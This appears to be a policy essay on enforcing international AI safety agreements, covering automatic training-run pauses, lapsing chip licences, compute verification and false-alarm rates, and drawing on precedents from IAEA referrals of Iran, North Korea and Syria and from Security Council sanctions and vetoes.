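Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a finding by experts would trigger a pause. The idea first appeared in *Time* in 2024, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) developed it in detail. Companies that develop models above a threshold of computing power would have to submit to audits. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model repeatedly during its development. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure the company paused, without a vote by any political body.

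The draft does not quite settle who bears the burden of proof. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it orders a pause only if they determine that the model does pose one. Many results could fall in between. Scholefield and her colleagues call evaluation an immature science, in which rewording a test can change the result, and they cite the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If unclear results lead to a pause, the institutes will stop many harmless models, but if work continues, the developer will benefit from every gap in the tests.

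Another difficulty is that a government could influence findings about its own country's models. The most revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearances, so each institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The others would then have to accept its results. An American institute would judge American models, and a government that wanted a training run to continue could put pressure on its own officials. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

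The draft treaty makes the order to pause a training run automatic, but it leaves compliance to the country where the company operates. Member states bear the final responsibility for enforcing the treaty, and it sets no penalty for a government that lets a run continue after an adverse finding.

### Chip licences that lapse

A licence built into the chips could stop a training run even if the host government did nothing. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described one version, called offline licensing. The licensing body uses a secret key to sign a small file that allows a chip a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature and counts its own operations. When it has used up its allowance, it slows down or stops until it receives a new signed file. The licensing body can therefore stop a training run by withholding the next file, without sending a command.

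This could work quickly enough to interrupt a large training run. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips would take nearly four months to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. With thirty-day licences, the company would have to renew three times before it finished, and the licensing body could refuse each time.

Who can stop a run depends on how many signatures the chip requires. If it needs one from Washington and one from Beijing, either government can stop the run. If it needs signatures from any three of five countries, no single government can stop a lawful run or keep a forbidden one going.

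In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. They were more hopeful about one design, which attaches a secure processor to the AI chip and puts both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Even if the work had started immediately, it would not have finished until late 2026.

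The tampering problem that Scher described in his August 2025 talk applies here too, since the chip's owner could attack the counter or the signature check. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that nobody has yet established how well some of these methods work in practice, unlike methods governments have used for decades in other fields. Chips that companies have already bought would need new parts or have to go out of use.

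Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. A treaty could, for example, let a data centre operate only while resident inspectors renewed its permit each month. But the host government would then have to shut the centre down if the permit lapsed, so the permit would lack the main advantage of the chip licence.

### Empty offices and false alarms

Each of these mechanisms leaves some decision to the ordinary rules, and opponents can concentrate on that decision.

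| Mechanism | What happens by default | What stops it | What opponents can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | UN sanctions return after 30 days | Nine Council votes for continued relief, and no veto | Block the committee's chair, reports and experts |
| WTO rulings | Members adopt the ruling | Agreement of all members, including the winner | Block the appointment of appeal judges |
| Challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 votes within 12 hours | Deny a majority for a finding afterwards |
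| Goldschmidt's resolution | The state must accept wider inspections, then limits | A new Council resolution | Delay the IAEA Board's finding |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States ensure a pause | No procedure in the draft | Refuse to halt a company at home |
| Lapsing chip licences | Chips slow down or stop | A new signed licence | Tamper with chips or use unlicensed ones |

An AI treaty would therefore need defaults for staff and money as well as for penalties. Inspectors and judges could stay in office until somebody replaced them, and last year's budget could continue until the members agreed on a new one. A ruling could become final if nobody decided the appeal within ninety days, which would remove the incentive to leave the appeal body empty. These defaults would have put experts in place to report who was breaking the Iran sanctions, though they would not have made Russia accept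 the sanctions.

A shortage of staff would affect chip licences differently. An office without staff could not sign licences, so lawful data centres would lose theirs along with forbidden ones. Most members would therefore have a strong interest in keeping the office open, but this would also give any member that could block its budget a powerful means of blackmail.

Automatic rules also protect a false accusation from obstruction as well as they protect a justified one. Under a rule like snapback, a permanent member of the Security Council that wrongly accuses a state can veto a resolution to stop the penalties, even if the other four permanent members recognise the error. If the accuser has no veto, and each of the five permanent members independently has an 80% chance of recognising the error, the resolution escapes a veto only when all five recognise it, which happens about 33% of the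 time.

Most mistakes with chip licences would probably be clerical. If 400 data centres renew every thirty days and 0.5% of renewals fail because of an error, there would be about 24 wrongful stoppages a year. Ninety-day licences would reduce this to about 8, but a licence would then run for 45 days on average after a breach, instead of 15.

A milder default would make these mistakes less harmful. Scher and Thiergart describe limits on how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips. The chips could still run models that answer customers' questions, but they could not be used efficiently in a large training run. If a lapsed licence triggered only these limits at a data centre, a hospital that relied on the centre's models could keep using them while somebody corrected the error.

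It should also be easier to end an automatic penalty than it was under Resolution 2231. The American representative told the Council in September 2025 that the restored sanctions could still be lifted through diplomacy. But that would normally take a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could each veto. The Council has sometimes avoided this problem by setting an end date, such as the one-year limit on its 2001 sanctions against Liberia. An AI treaty could make a pause begin automatically and end after sixty days unless the agency's board confirmed it. The accused state would need votes to end the pause within that time, and the accuser would need votes to extend it.

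Such a rule suits a pause better than an embargo, because a heavy penalty can destroy the agreement it is meant to protect. Resolution 2231 notes Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. A country that lost its chip supply automatically might respond by leaving the AI agreement and expelling the inspectors, and the other members would have had no chance to decide whether punishing the breach was worth that risk.

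## How a verification agency establishes that a breach has occurred

An agency fine, a Security Council embargo, a national import ban and an automatic pause all depend on a finding that someone has broken the agreement. If that finding is wrong, a fast and certain penalty does more harm than a slow one, because nobody has time to notice the mistake before the penalty takes effect.

The agency needs to be more certain of a breach before it imposes a heavier penalty. The threshold for halting a suspected training run, *C / (C + H)*, also applies to penalties if *C* is the harm of punishing an innocent country and *H* is the harm of letting a guilty one go unpunished. If punishing an innocent country is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the agency should be at least 90% sure before it punishes a country.

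Courts and investigators follow a similar principle without using numbers. In its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that charges of such gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". The OPCW team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria needs only "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions, but it cannot punish anyone. An AI treaty could also set several standards, requiring reasonable suspicion for a short halt and near certainty for an embargo.

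### What inspectors could measure

The simplest evidence is a count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in, using cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. The count gives an upper bound on how much computation a site could have done. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a site with 20,000 chips would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors could therefore rule out such a run there in the past year without examining the site's logs. At a site with 200,000 chips, the count would only show that the run was possible.

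Electricity use gives another estimate of how much work the chips did. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to tell from power readings what kind of work the chips were doing. This would be easier if the operator briefly let inspectors see the code, because the inspectors could then learn what the readings look like during known jobs.

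Records of computation can show more. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check whether the register is true. They might rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They also add up the unverified chip time and assess whether it would have been enough for a forbidden run.

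A site where 100,000 of these chips work for 120 days has 12 million chip-days available. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, a forbidden run needs about 11.6 million chip-days, so inspectors can rule one out by verifying that about 430,000 chip-days went to other work. Under the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's drafts, a forbidden run needs only about 11,600 chip-days, so inspectors would have to verify more than 99.9% of the site's chip time. The lower limit may make the world safer, but it also makes compliance much harder to prove.

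Inspectors need documents and testimony to establish whether a company meant two training runs to form one larger run, because meters and logs don't show intent. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. But an employee's tip may be mistaken or malicious, so it is better as a reason to inspect than as proof.

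Governments sometimes pay for such tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle. An AI agency without the power to fine would need another source of money for rewards.

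States can also collect some evidence without entering the country. Satellites can detect large buildings and their heat, and customs records can show where chips have gone. These sources help find undeclared data centres, but they do not show what the chips are computing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, made a similar point about Iran's nuclear sites in October 2026, telling the Security Council that satellites could not replace access on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

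Researchers are fairly hopeful about combining these methods but much less confident in any single one. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent approaches that use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They cautioned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will, but expect many methods to be hard to protect against a determined state.

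### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 sites a year, and 20 of them have a forbidden training run. If the test detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm at 5% of lawful sites, it will flag 18 of the 20 breaches and 49 of the 980 lawful sites. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. If each alarm led straight to a penalty, the agency would punish 49 innocent operators.

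A more sensitive test would hardly help, because even if it detected every breach, only 29% of alarms would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of real alarms to about 65%.

The agency can also require a different test to confirm the alarm. The table assumes that all tests have the same error rates and err independently.

| Tests that must all raise an alarm | Breaches flagged, out of 20 | Lawful sites flagged, out of 980 | Share of flagged sites with a breach |
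|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Two | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Three | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

Two tests still fall short of the 90% standard for the penalty described earlier. Three meet it easily, but then more than a quarter of the breaches go unconfirmed. These figures also assume that the tests are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a faulty clock has corrupted a site's logs, two teams that read the same logs will make the same mistake. A power reading and an interview are more likely to fail for different reasons, so it matters that Baker and colleagues describe a variety of methods.

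These error rates are illustrative, because no international inspection system for AI exists in which to measure them. A real agency would need to run trial inspections at sites whose activities it already knew. Without them, neither the agency nor the accused would know how likely an alarm was to indicate a real breach.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with a similar problem that nuclear negotiators faced in 1963. Seismographs could detect underground explosions, but they also detected earthquakes, and telling the two apart sometimes required an on-site inspection. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

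### When inspectors cannot rule out a breach

On 13 November 2026, Grossi reported that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of the nuclear material Iran had declared, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. To prove diversion, the agency would need evidence that Iran had moved material to a forbidden or undeclared use. Grossi reported only that his inspectors could not rule it out, because they did not know where the material was.

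Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had been unable to visit Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. They could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken series of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets inspectors rely on earlier counts. An AI agency could also lose continuity of knowledge if nobody monitored a data centre's chips for a year.

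Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard agreement with states, the Board may report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state is building a bomb. The Board may do so if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. It must take account of how much assurance the inspections have provided, and must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

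Failure to cooperate can itself also be a breach. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for repeatedly failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. The wording appears in Grossi's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The Board did not have to prove what had happened to the material.

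An AI treaty should distinguish between finding that a company obstructed an inspection and finding that it trained a forbidden model, because the two findings justify different remedies. If a company refuses to let inspectors into its data centre, the agency can prove the refusal on the same day, but it cannot infer from this alone that a forbidden model exists. The refusal justifies keeping the chips switched off until inspectors have access, but not a penalty for illegal training.

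A state may also have a reason for the missing evidence. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks on Iran had created an unprecedented situation, and Iran argued that it could not discuss normal inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. A data centre could lose its logs in a fire. The agency should therefore say what it needs and set a deadline before it draws conclusions from missing evidence. According to Tabnak, the IAEA gave Iran such a warning on 29 January 2026, writing that it would be unable to exclude diversion without information and access.

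Judges have sometimes allowed more inference when the accused controls the evidence. After mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in 1946, Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ therefore let Britain rely more on circumstantial evidence, but only if the facts left "no room" for reasonable doubt. This seems a sensible rule for an AI agency as well. If a state refused to give inspectors access, other evidence of a breach would become more persuasive, but the agency would still need that evidence to establish the breach.

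### Intelligence from governments

The first evidence of a secret data centre would probably come from a government's spies. An agency would miss serious breaches if it refused such information, but if it accepted the information without checking it, the country with the best intelligence service could use the agency for its own ends.

Intelligence from member states has helped the IAEA, but some of it has been false. In February 1993, the agency showed its Board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which helped justify a demand for a special inspection. Ten years later, the United States gave it documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency checked them, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director-general, told the Security Council in March 2003 that they were not authentic.

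An AI treaty could let inspectors use secret information from governments to choose where to look, but require any finding of a breach to rest on evidence that the inspectors have checked and the accused can respond to. Some breaches would then go unproven, because the government that supplied the information would rather lose the case than expose its source.

Inspectors also need to avoid looking like spies. In November 2026, Iran objected to an American reward of 20 million dollars for information about its nuclear work. The Business Times reported that Iran argued the money might tempt IAEA staff to gather intelligence for Washington, and that Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. The temptation could be greater in AI, because inspectors might see methods worth far more than the reward to a competitor.

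### Experts, governments or judges

An expert panel would be the best judge of whether a run exceeded a limit on computation, since that is mostly a matter of measurement. It could decide in days and apply the same method to every country. It is less suited to legal questions, such as whether a state is responsible for a company that ignored the state's orders. Governments might also reject an unwelcome finding by unelected officials.

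Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, technical staff collect and analyse data from monitoring stations, but member states make the final judgement on the nature of an event. This protects the staff from accusations of bias, but it also lets two governments interpret the same data differently.

Governments on a board bear the consequences of their finding, and other governments may take it more seriously than a report by staff. But board members also consider their alliances when they vote. In June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although all its members had the same report from the director-general. The vote reflects the governments' judgments of both the evidence and the consequences of a finding, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

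How votes are weighted could make this worse. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States and China would have the most influence over findings about themselves. If all countries had equal votes, those without large data centres could decide what happens to those that have them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer compromises by requiring, for some of its most important decisions, two-thirds of all votes and separate majorities among developed and developing countries. An AI treaty could require separate majorities among countries with many chips and countries with few. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto. Barring the accused country from voting would remove its veto but leave its main rival to decide for the group.

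A court would hear both sides and publish its reasons, and its judges would not take instructions from governments. But a judgment can take years: Bosnia brought its genocide case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1993 and waited fourteen. Courts can order temporary measures faster. In 1999, one day after Germany asked it to act, the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him the same day. The court later ruled that the order had been binding.

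States cannot challenge most nuclear findings before judges. The IAEA's standard agreement sends many disputes to arbitration, but it excludes disputes over a Board finding under paragraph 19 and over action the Board takes because of it. A state therefore cannot delay a referral with a lawsuit. This exclusion is easier to accept when a finding leads to another debate in the Security Council than when it leads to an immediate penalty.

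*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends a general convention with a more specific protocol on safety and security. Under the protocol, a council could make the main political decisions, a commission could give scientific advice, an agency could set standards and monitor how parties carry them out, and an adjudication mechanism could settle disputes. A joint laboratory would develop very high-risk AI, which the protocol would forbid elsewhere.

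In a dispute over a training run, the agency would presumably supply the measurements and the commission would advise on how to interpret them. The adjudicators could settle disagreements over the facts or the rules before the council chose a response. This would keep evidence, finding and penalty largely separate. It would work less well if the council could act while the case was still open, so the treaty would have to specify which decisions must wait. Having the same agency write the standards and check compliance could also create a conflict, because its staff may be slow to admit that a standard is unclear.

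The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part proposal in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The argument for restraint depends heavily on these checks, since neither government is likely to hold back for long if it cannot tell whether the other is doing so. An independent auditor also gives the agency better evidence than the company's own account of its training runs. All three checks provide evidence, but somebody must still decide whether an adverse audit amounts to a breach and what should follow.

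### What happened when sanctions came without a hearing

In October 2001, a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people it associated with Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The European Union froze his assets within days. Nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a chance to answer it, and he could not appeal to any court or independent body at the UN.

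Kadi sued in the EU courts. In September 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had violated his rights to a defence, to effective judicial review and to property. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct the procedure. The European Commission sent him a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again that November.

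He won again in July 2013, when the court held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the EU authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations against him. The UN had already taken him off its list in October 2012.

The judgments did not require a hearing before every freeze, because a warning could let a person move the money. The authorities could act first and give their reasons promptly afterwards. They could also rely on secret evidence, but only if they showed it to the court, which could decide whether the secrecy was justified.

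The EU court reviewed only the European measure and had no power to cancel the UN listing. For almost the whole dispute, the UN Charter therefore required EU governments to freeze Kadi's assets while their own courts were finding the freeze unlawful. An AI agency would face the same danger if it relied on national authorities to block a company's accounts or chip purchases. The company could challenge the measure in domestic courts, and the authorities would lose if the agency had given them only a conclusion, without the evidence for it. Governments do not have the same individual rights, so the Kadi cases protect companies and executives much more than states.

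The Security Council responded to such criticism by creating an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee decides unanimously to keep it or a committee member takes the case to the Council. A similar reviewer for AI penalties would give an innocent company a way to get its penalty lifted without having to win diplomatic support from governments.

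### Stop orders that lapse

A temporary stop order lets the agency act on an alarm before it has proof. In the example of 1,000 checks, a single alarm means a 27% chance of a breach. If a forbidden run would do twenty times as much harm as a mistaken halt, a halt is justified when the chance of a breach is above about 5%, so one alarm is easily enough. If the run would do only twice as much harm, the chance would have to be above 33%, and one alarm would not be enough.

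The agency could give the operator its reasons on the day of the halt, as the Kadi judgments would suggest. It could also send a separate team to repeat the check by another method within ten days. If the second check found nothing, the order would end. Otherwise, the order would lapse unless the body responsible for findings confirmed it by the thirtieth day.

The second test would greatly reduce the work lost to false alarms. If all 49 lawful sites in the example stopped for thirty days, they would lose 1,470 days of work in total. With a second test on the tenth day, all but two or three could restart that day, and the total would fall to about 540 days. It would also wrongly clear about two of the 18 real breaches, so the agency should keep watching the sites it releases.

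A deadline gives the accused a reason to delay. The treaty could pause the deadline while a government keeps inspectors out, so that an operator could not avoid inspection by waiting for the order to expire. The agency should not be able to issue a new thirty-day order on the same evidence. Compensating operators for mistaken halts would make them less hostile to the system and give the agency a financial reason to improve its tests.

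In June 2026, the American government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models before any outside body had tested the evidence, and the restrictions lasted until the government itself decided to lift them. The episode shows why the end of a halt needs as much attention as its beginning. In response, Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for an option between inaction and a shutdown. An agency could offer one by limiting a suspected site to serving existing models while inspectors checked the training logs.

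## What the Security Council did with the breaches referred to it

By the autumn of 2026, the IAEA Board had reported six countries to the Security Council, two of them twice, and Russia had brought one complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Romania and Libya were already cooperating when the Board reported them. In 1992 a new Romanian government asked for an inspection, which revealed secret plutonium separation under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, and the Board reported the country three months later, praising its cooperation. Iraq had not cooperated, but it had just lost the Gulf War, and the ceasefire terms already banned it from developing nuclear weapons. The Board found it in non-compliance on 18 July 1991. Twenty-eight days later, the Council unanimously ordered it to stop almost all nuclear work, a faster binding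 order than any later referral has produced.

The table covers the other cases. It gives votes in the order for, against and abstaining, and counts a Council measure as binding if it rests on Chapter VII.

| Case | Finding | Referral | First binding measure | Days from referral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 1 April 1993 | Same day (28–2–4) | None; a non-binding appeal on 11 May 1993 (13–0–2) | 40 to the appeal | A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production until 2002 |
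| North Korea, 2003 | 12 February 2003 | Same day (31–0–2) | Sanctions on 14 October 2006 (15–0–0) | 1,340 | Sanctions followed a nuclear test; North Korea carried out five more |
| Iran, 2005–06 | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) | Order to suspend enrichment on 31 July 2006 (14–1–0) | 177 | Sanctions from December 2006, nuclear deal in 2015 |
| Syria, 2011 | 9 June 2011 | Same day (17–6–11) | None | No measure | The Council discussed the case in private |
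| Russia's biological weapons complaint, 2022 | None, only Russia's accusation | 24 October 2022 | None; a draft setting up an inquiry failed on 2 November (2–3–10) | 9 to the failed vote | No investigation |
| Iran, 2025–26 | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) | None by late October 2026 | 48 to the first briefing | Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites in November |

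### North Korea, Iran and Syria before 2025

North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. After the agency's Board demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal. Direct talks with the United States achieved more. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in October 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

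That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. In February 2003 the Board reported North Korea to the Council a second time, with no votes against. The Council discussed the case in April but adopted nothing, while China hosted talks among six countries. In July 2006, after a series of North Korean missile tests, the Council demanded a halt to the missile programme but did not cite Chapter VII. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

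The Council had known for more than three years that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement when North Korea tested the nuclear weapon that the safeguards were meant to prevent. The test changed the minds of China and Russia, and once they were willing, the Council was able to act within a week.

Iran's first referral went better. In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work for many years. Russia and China abstained, and the Board put off reporting Iran to the Council to leave time for talks. Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006, and this time both countries voted for referral. The Council first issued a statement asking Iran to stop, then ordered it to suspend enrichment by the end of August. It imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006, 455 days after the Board's finding.

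Iran did not suspend enrichment. It had one working group of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 and about 19,000 installed centrifuges by 2013. It eventually accepted limits in the 2015 deal, more than nine years after the referral and after the United States and the European Union had added much heavier sanctions of their own.

The Syrian case began in September 2007, when Israel bombed a building in the desert. Syria cleared the site, let inspectors visit once, and refused to let them return. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. The Board's resolution referring the case to the Council passed with only 17 of 35 possible votes, and Russia and China were among the six opponents. Russia argued that a building which no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council has never acted on the referral.

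Russia's argument points to a difficulty with Article 39 of the Charter, under which the Council determines whether there is a threat now. A state could make the same argument about a forbidden training run that had already ended, especially if it claimed to have deleted the model. States that wanted the Council to act would have to persuade it that copies remained or that the state was likely to run another.

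In 2022 Russia itself was the accuser, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. After a meeting of the treaty's parties in September ended without an agreed conclusion, Russia put a draft resolution for an inquiry to the Council. Only China joined it in voting in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, so the resolution fell seven votes short and would have failed without a veto. This is the only case in the table in which a permanent member was among the accused. Most of the Council evidently found Russia's case unconvincing, so the vote is little guide to how it would treat a well-documented accusation. But the United States could have blocked the inquiry even if the evidence had been strong and the other fourteen members had voted for it.

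### Iran, from the 2025 finding to the 2026 referral

The finding of 12 June 2025 concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the IAEA had spent years trying to get Iran to explain. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel had prepared the attack long before, so the vote probably did not cause it. Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

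The Board did not report the finding to the Council immediately. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, and the Board needed a further resolution to send one. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore the UN sanctions in September 2025 without any referral.

In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium. The resolution did not repeat the finding of non-compliance. The Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune described the omission as deliberate and compared it to the months between the finding in 2005 and the referral in 2006. If the Board was holding back a referral to encourage cooperation, it did not work. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by cancelling its September arrangement with the agency for resuming inspections.

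The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September, 454 days after the finding, the Board voted to report Iran to the Council. Twenty years earlier, the whole process from the Board's finding to the Council's sanctions had taken 455 days.

Accounts of this referral disagree about when the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026. But the September resolution mentions two earlier resolutions. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the first, of 12 June 2025, found Iran in non-compliance, and the second, of June 2026, made the demands about uranium stocks. The agency's own November report also dates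 the finding to June 2025.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. Eight members abstained, and another could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The referral received 23 votes in favour, four more than the finding, although some of the Board's seats had changed hands between the two votes.

Iran rejected the referral. Its foreign ministry spokesman said there was no basis for it "because Iran has not been in non-compliance", according to IntelliNews, and that the attacks had caused the situation described as a violation. Its ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". These are serious objections to blaming Iran for everything inspectors could not check after June 2025, but they do not rebut the original finding, which the Board adopted before the attacks.

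Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision to refer Iran lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Few people expected sanctions to follow. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia or China could veto any sanctions.

#### What the Council did next

Russia and China continued trying to keep Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's agenda, as they had in March. They failed to prevent a meeting in June, where Liberia's representative warned against letting procedural disagreement become "a substitute for action", according to a United Nations record. On 17 September, eight days after the referral, Russia again disputed the Council's right to meet on the subject, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*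 (2026). Russia and China then vetoed the expert panel on the restored sanctions.

The sanctions still had some effect. On 14 September the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation missed the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna because of a UN travel ban. Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026) explains that Austria asked for an exemption and the UN sanctions committee refused it after the United States objected. The committee decides by consensus, so the United States could block the exemption, just as Russia and China can block the committee's reports.

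The Council first heard from Grossi about the referral on 27 October. Russia and China again lost a vote on whether to hold the meeting, by 11 to 2, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Grossi said that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed facilities, but repeated that such monitoring could not replace inspections. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that he praised mediation by Oman, Pakistan, Qatar and Egypt, and suggested returning to the cancelled inspection arrangement. Iran's representative accused the Council of a double standard for staying silent about the American and Israeli attacks.

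President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. But JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran was still withholding information and access when Grossi addressed the Board on 18 November. The Bushehr power plant remained the exception. Seventy days is too short a time to judge a referral, and the fighting makes this one especially hard to judge, because an attacked country has a reason to hide its uranium that it would not have in peacetime.

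### Vetoes against investigators

A permanent member can also use its veto to stop the Council from learning what happened. Russia used its veto to end investigations into Syria and North Korea that it had earlier voted to create.

The Syrian investigation began in a period of cooperation. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Russia persuaded Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Council unanimously endorsed the plan 37 days after the attack, and by June 2014 Syria had shipped out its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Reports of chlorine attacks continued, so in August 2015 the Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, with staff from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group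 for using mustard gas.

In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The mechanism was due to report on the attack on 26 October, three weeks before its mandate ran out. Russia wanted to see the report before deciding on a renewal. On 24 October it vetoed a draft resolution that would have extended the mandate for a year, although eleven members voted in favour. The mechanism then reported that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town, which they had judged too dangerous, and had not taken samples at the airbase from which the attack supposedly came.

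Russia proposed its own renewal, which would have sent the investigators back to redo the work, but only four members supported it. Russia vetoed an American draft on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese draft that would have extended the mechanism for just thirty days, so the mechanism closed. Some of Russia's criticisms of the method were reasonable, since evidence from the site would have been stronger, but the thirty-day extension would have given the Council time to discuss them.

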